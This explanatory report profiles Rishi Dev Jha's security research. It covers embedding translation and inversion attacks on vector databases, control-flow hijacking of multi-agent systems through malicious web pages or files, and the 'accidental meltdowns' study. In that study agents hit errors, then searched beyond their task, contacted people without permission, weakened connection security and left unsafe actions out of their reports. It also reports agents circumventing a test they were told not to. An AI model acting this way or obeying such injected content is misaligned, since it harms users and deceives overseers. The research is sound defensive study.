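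These tests also gave the attacker a large advantage, because the translators had learned from a million Wikipedia-style embeddings made by the "unknown" encoder. An attacker who stole only a hospital's vectors would have to train on those, matched against whatever text they could find. Jha and colleagues did not test that case.

In five of the ten translation directions involving CLIP, a model that handles both images and text, the right match ranked first 13% of the time or less, although CLIP to Granite, an IBM encoder, reached 72%. In an image search using captions translated from Granite to CLIP, the right picture was among the top 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, which is well above chance but not very useful. CLIP's own embeddings reached 75%.

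Training is also unreliable. When the two encoders had different backbones, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and the main results come from the best of several runs. An attacker has no matched pairs for measuring accuracy, so they would need another way to tell which run had worked. Results also depend on how much data has leaked. The right match came first 1% of the time with 10,000 GTE vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million.

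### What an attacker learns

Jha and colleagues tried two ways to extract information from translated vectors. The first, attribute inference, embeds a list of possible labels and picks those closest to the translated vector. For hospital records, the labels were 2,673 disease descriptions, and an attempt succeeded if any of the ten closest was correct. When vectors were translated between models with different backbones, the attack succeeded on 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors and 76% to 100% for someone with the right encoder.

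The second is inversion, using a tool from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025). A language model generates continuations of a text, and the tool keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. Unlike vec2text, it doesn't need a new model for each encoder.

With the best pair of encoders, the attack extracted information from 80% of a sample of 50 emails from Enron, the defunct energy company. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and a typical pair would score lower. GPT-4o counted a reconstruction as a success if it leaked *any* information about the original, so a correct guess at the topic could count. The attack produced "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec" from an email saying that an expense report was ready for approval. Other reconstructions included names of people and companies. The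 researchers did not report how often GPT-4o would find a leak when given a reconstruction of an unrelated email, so it's hard to know how many successes were luck.

Collin Zhang and colleagues had found that 82% to 92% of emails leaked information on almost the same test when they used the true encoder. Translation therefore seems to reduce leakage only slightly for the best pair, but the test is easy to pass.

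Jha and colleagues conclude that embeddings reveal "(almost) as much as their inputs", echoing the title of Morris's 2023 paper. This is fair for short texts when the attacker has the encoder, but it goes well beyond the evidence for translated embeddings, from which attacks have recovered topics, some names and some diagnoses. Collin Zhang and colleagues advise treating leaked embeddings like leaked documents, which still seems right because a company cannot recall stolen vectors when a better attack is developed.

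### A rotation is enough

Within five months, Dar, an independent researcher, introduced a better method for the translation step. He reran the main test on all 20 directions with his method, mini-vec2vec, which uses only linear algebra. It subtracts the average vector from each space and groups the embeddings into 20 clusters. It then pairs up the two encoders' clusters by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others, and repeats this 30 times to average out mistakes. It uses the paired clusters to roughly match individual vectors, then computes the best rotation from those matches and refines it.

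From GTE to GTR, Dar's method ranked the right match first 98% of the time, compared with 91% for vec2vec, and its lowest figure for any direction was 96%. It used about 26,000 vectors from each encoder. A run takes under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card. The average similarity was only 0.52 because Dar had removed the shared component, which again shows that average similarity is a poor measure by itself. GTE and GTR needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and some runs still ended at around 90%.

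Dar's result strengthens the main claim of the vec2vec paper and makes the attack more worrying. If a rotation is enough, these encoders have nearly the same geometry. But Dar tested the same five encoders on the same kind of text and did not try to extract any information.

Syrota and colleagues argue that the rotation comes partly from the training objective, which places text embeddings on a sphere. Models trained in other ways can stretch or bend their spaces, so ordinary distances no longer match between models. The group's method instead measures distances along the underlying data, and it outperformed mini-vec2vec on image models and models of single cells. Balestriero and LeCun proved that one family of models learns the same representation up to a rotation (*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, 2026), but Syrota and colleagues point out that the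 proof requires the models to be trained with the same loss and the same data.

### Doubts about convergence

The original hypothesis has met more resistance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with a model's width and depth even when two representations are unrelated. When they measured this effect by shuffling the matched inputs and corrected for it, most of the apparent global convergence between image and language models disappeared. The representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove a real trend because it adjusts for taking the best score over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

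This dispute doesn't undermine vec2vec's central result. The right match would come first about once in 8,192 attempts by chance, and inflated similarity scores can't explain a rate of 91%. More relevant evidence comes from Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), who compared Mistral and OpenAI embeddings in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*. They found that short distances agree closely while long ones are almost uncorrelated. This is in some tension with Dar's rotation, which preserves every distance, but the encoders were different, and finding the right match mainly requires near neighbours to stay near. With only 15 known pairs, Chen and colleagues could link over 90% of the shared items in one dataset.

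Shared architecture may also explain some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to one another (0.864 on a standard score) than trained ones were (0.612). Jha and colleagues did not test vec2vec on untrained encoders, which would have been a useful control.

### Protecting a vector database

In 2023, Morris and colleagues found that adding a small amount of random noise to stored embeddings cut vec2text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original level and made search only 2% worse. But the newer inversion tool still works at that noise level. Seputis and colleagues prefer quantisation, which stores each number less precisely. It also weakened vec2text while preserving search quality, and it is simpler to apply.

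Other defences disguise the vectors with a secret transformation. Multiplying them all by a secret number doesn't protect them, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out, because an attacker can rescale every vector to length 1. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), a secret rotation reduced a measure of text overlap from 0.207 to 0.073, but an attacker who found the key on the server raised it to 0.215. The work on translation suggests that the attacker may not need the key, because a rotated database is in effect the output of another unknown encoder, and mini-vec2vec finds rotations without matched pairs.

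*Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports that transforming embeddings cut vec2text's score from 52 to below 3 out of 100, with about a 1% loss in search accuracy. But vec2text is trained to invert vectors from a particular encoder, so its low score doesn't show that the transformation would stop an attacker who first translates the vectors into that encoder's space.

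## What did the work on teams of AI agents find, and what is Jha working on now?

Jha's earlier projects each attacked a single model or encoder, but in 2025 Jha turned to systems in which several AI agents work together. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that one malicious web page or file can take over such a system. In the experiments, agents ran an attacker's code on the user's machine or sent out private data, although the user had asked for something harmless. The paper appeared at COLM 2025, a conference on language models. Its first author, Harold Triedman, is also at Cornell and has written two later papers with Jha.

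### How agents divide the work

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to browse the web, read files, run code or send email. A multi-agent system divides the tools among several agents that work on one task. An orchestrator, usually also a language model, selects which agent acts next. If a user asks for a chart of some figures on a website, the orchestrator might send a browsing agent to fetch the figures and then have a coding agent draw the chart.

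The orchestrator receives only the browsing agent's report, not the website itself. The report can contain two kinds of information. Data are the content the task is about, such as the figures. Status messages describe how the work is going, for example that a download has finished or that a file won't open, and the orchestrator uses them to revise its plan. Both arrive as ordinary text, so the orchestrator can't easily distinguish a status message about something that happened to the agent from one that a stranger wrote on a web page.

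Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, an idea that dates from 1988. The deputy is a program with permission to do something sensitive, and an attacker without that permission tricks it into doing so. In a multi-agent system, one agent reads untrusted content and passes it on as its own report. The orchestrator treats the report as trustworthy because it comes from another agent in the system, and tells an agent with more powerful tools to act on it. In this attack, called control-flow hijacking, the attacker changes which agents the system calls and what it asks them to do.

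In *Hacking AI agents*, a lecture at Cornell Tech, Jha (2025) argued that every step in such an attack can look appropriate by itself and only looks wrong when compared with the user's original request. The attack also exploits abilities that people want agents to have, such as reading the web, running code, and changing plans when something fails. Giving a system only the tools it needs is sensible, but it doesn't help when the task requires the dangerous tool.

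### How often the attack worked

Triedman and colleagues tested five orchestrator set-ups built with three popular open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The malicious content was text or an image on a website, or a text or video file on the user's machine. The researchers ran each variant ten times in a controlled environment.

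On average, malicious web content achieved the attacker's goal in 45% to 64% of trials. For comparison, the team tried three templates from earlier research on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a user's task. Those worked 0% to 1% of the time. With GPT-4o, the web attacks succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator, and some other combinations of model and orchestrator reached 100%. The published averages don't equal the simple means of the results for each model, so they are best read as approximate, but the gap between the web attacks and the earlier templates is too large for this to change the conclusion.

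More importantly, the attacks could succeed even when individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused to carry out the harmful action. Jha described a CrewAI run in which the orchestrator identified a file as unsafe to run and opted only to read it. When the first attempt at reading it did not produce what the user had asked for, the system went back and ran the file. In a preliminary test, the commercial assistant Copilot tried to run code that it had refused to run when asked directly, and failed only because it lacked web access.

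These two cases are anecdotes, but the likely explanation is that an orchestrator receives a refusal as one more status message and may treat it as an obstacle to work around. Testing each model separately therefore isn't enough to show that a system built from those models is safe.

### How new is control-flow hijacking?

Triedman and colleagues distinguish hijacking, which misdirects the coordination between agents, from ordinary indirect prompt injection, which tries to make one agent follow the attacker's instructions. They accept that the malicious inputs look similar. The distinction is useful for designing defences, but hijacking is probably better described as a kind of prompt injection than as a separate threat. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) themselves call the false error messages from the 2025 work "prompt injection vectors".

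The 0% to 1% baseline may also exaggerate the difference between the two. It covers only three fixed templates, and an attacker who adapted an ordinary injection to the system might have done much better. So the experiment shows that content disguised as a status message works better than those three templates, but not that it works better than prompt injection in general.

The underlying weakness is not new either. Jha told the students that "everyone in security knows this, but nobody in AI does". The 2025 paper added evidence that widely used agent frameworks had the weakness and that attackers could often exploit it.

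Others soon built on the finding. Four months after the paper, the security company Trail of Bits released *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), which recreates the attack on Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework not among the original three. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) treats threats from interacting agents as a field of its own and includes much broader dangers, such as agents that secretly collude or spread corrupted data through a network. Hijacking, by contrast, requires only one misled agent and an orchestrator that trusts it.

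The team tested no defences in the 2025 paper, so the success rates it reports are for unprotected systems. Jha, Triedman, Justin Wagle and Shmatikov have since written a paper on defences against such hijacking. ML Anthology's page *Jha, Rishi Dev* lists it under ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### Newer agents, with no attacker

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are now old models, and the group's 2026 evidence on newer ones concerns accidents instead of attacks. During the hijacking experiments, the researchers had noticed agents doing harmful things that no one had told them to do. One AutoGen system read a harmless file as requested, then explored the folder on its own, found an attack file stored there for another test, and ran it.

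In May 2026 Jha and Triedman, the joint first authors, published a systematic study of this behaviour with Arkaprabha Bhattacharya and Shmatikov. They define an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to an ordinary error, with no attacker involved. They built software that simulates errors such as a missing file, a denied permission or a web page that no longer exists, and gave agents simple tasks in which they met these errors. The tests covered seven kinds of error, five agent systems and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and, in a small pilot, Claude Opus 4.8.

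Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 64.9% included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. Agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user. Even when an unsafe action succeeded, they failed to mention it 41% of the time. A language model graded the runs, and in a check of 260 behaviours it agreed with human experts on 96.5% of behaviour labels and 89.2% of severity ratings. In 406 successful runs without errors, it flagged only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

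Every run behind the 64.9% figure contained an error, and the result depends heavily on which error it was, so the figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave in everyday use. When a local file was missing, agents running GPT-5 searched outside the scope of the task in 53 of 72 runs. A missing software component led to only six medium- or high-severity behaviours in 72 runs, and a partly loaded web page led to four.

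The type of agent system also matters. The table shows how many of each system's 120 runs contained each behaviour, at medium or high severity, when a web page was missing. Every run used GPT-5.

| Behaviour | Claw Code | OpenAI Codex | HAL Generalist Agent | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing websites beyond the task | 0 | 18 | 83 | 49 |
| Contacting other people without permission | 0 | 40 | 65 | 8 |
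| False or unsupported claims | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| Weakening the security of connections | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

Since the model is the same, the differences must come mostly from the software that gives it tools and instructions. Developers could presumably use that software to prevent some of these failures, though no system in the table avoided them all.

One accident happened while the researchers were setting up the study. They asked an agent running GPT-5.2 to fetch a text file from a researcher's website, but the file did not exist. The agent then searched the researcher's code repositories and read every text file it could find there. One was an AI safety benchmark that included requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the incident eventually involved university administrators and campus security.

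More capable models were not safer. Five of the thirteen kinds of behaviour became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. All five involve searching too widely or getting round a security barrier, which takes some skill. Making GPT-5 reason for longer did not reduce the rate of meltdowns. Jha and colleagues caution that they made fewer runs with models other than GPT-5, so the evidence for a general trend is limited.

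Runs with a meltdown also tended to be longer than runs that hit an error without one. This suggests a simple precaution of stopping an agent after a set number of steps. In a preliminary analysis, however, step limits that prevented meltdowns also made agents finish their tasks much less often.

The study didn't include an attacker, so it can't show whether the 2025 attack would still work. But hijacking depends on agents' eagerness to get past obstacles, which these newer agents still showed. An attacker who can invent an obstacle would probably find that eagerness useful. Coding assistants such as Codex also had meltdowns, so the problem isn't confined to teams of agents.

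A November 2026 study by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School provides recent evidence on trust between agents. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), Vaid gave coding agents a defective automated test and told them not to circumvent it. In one team experiment, 94% of agents circumvented it anyway after seeing a colleague's shortcut accepted, compared with 4% of agents who saw only legitimate work. In another, a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, yet 59 of 172 agents still broke the rule.

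Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised that the test was faulty in all 84 trials where it saw a colleague's accepted shortcut. Copying a shortcut differs from obeying a hijacked report, and Vaid's experiments were done in a laboratory. Still, they suggest that many current agents give a colleague's work too much weight, and that the choice of model can make a large difference.

### Microsoft, MATS and views on AI risk

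Jha was a research intern at Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft's profile lists two recent interests: the geometry that embeddings share across models, which is the subject of vec2vec, and the security of multi-agent systems, including how agents communicate and how orchestrators direct them. Jha now seems to work mainly on multi-agent security, as the papers Jha has released since vec2vec are about agents. In autumn 2025 Jha was also a teaching assistant for Cornell Tech's course on trustworthy AI, which included the *Hacking AI agents* lecture.

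*Agent Meltdowns* acknowledges funding from a MATS Fellowship for Jha, among other sources. MATS is a research and mentoring programme that describes its focus as "reducing risks from unaligned AI". The fellowship connects Jha with researchers who worry about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, whereas most of Jha's papers concern human attackers. *Agent Meltdowns* falls between these two concerns, because the harm comes from the agent's own choices but the agent is trying to help.

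Jha does not appear to have signed any public statement on AI risk, and seems to have discussed the subject publicly only in the papers and the lecture. The lecture begins with a friend who is worried about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and about people misusing chatbots. Jha accepts that such threats pose some risk, but argues that this view of AI safety "misses critical threats introduced by modern AI systems". Jha has in mind agents that already take consequential actions based on content they have no good reason to trust.
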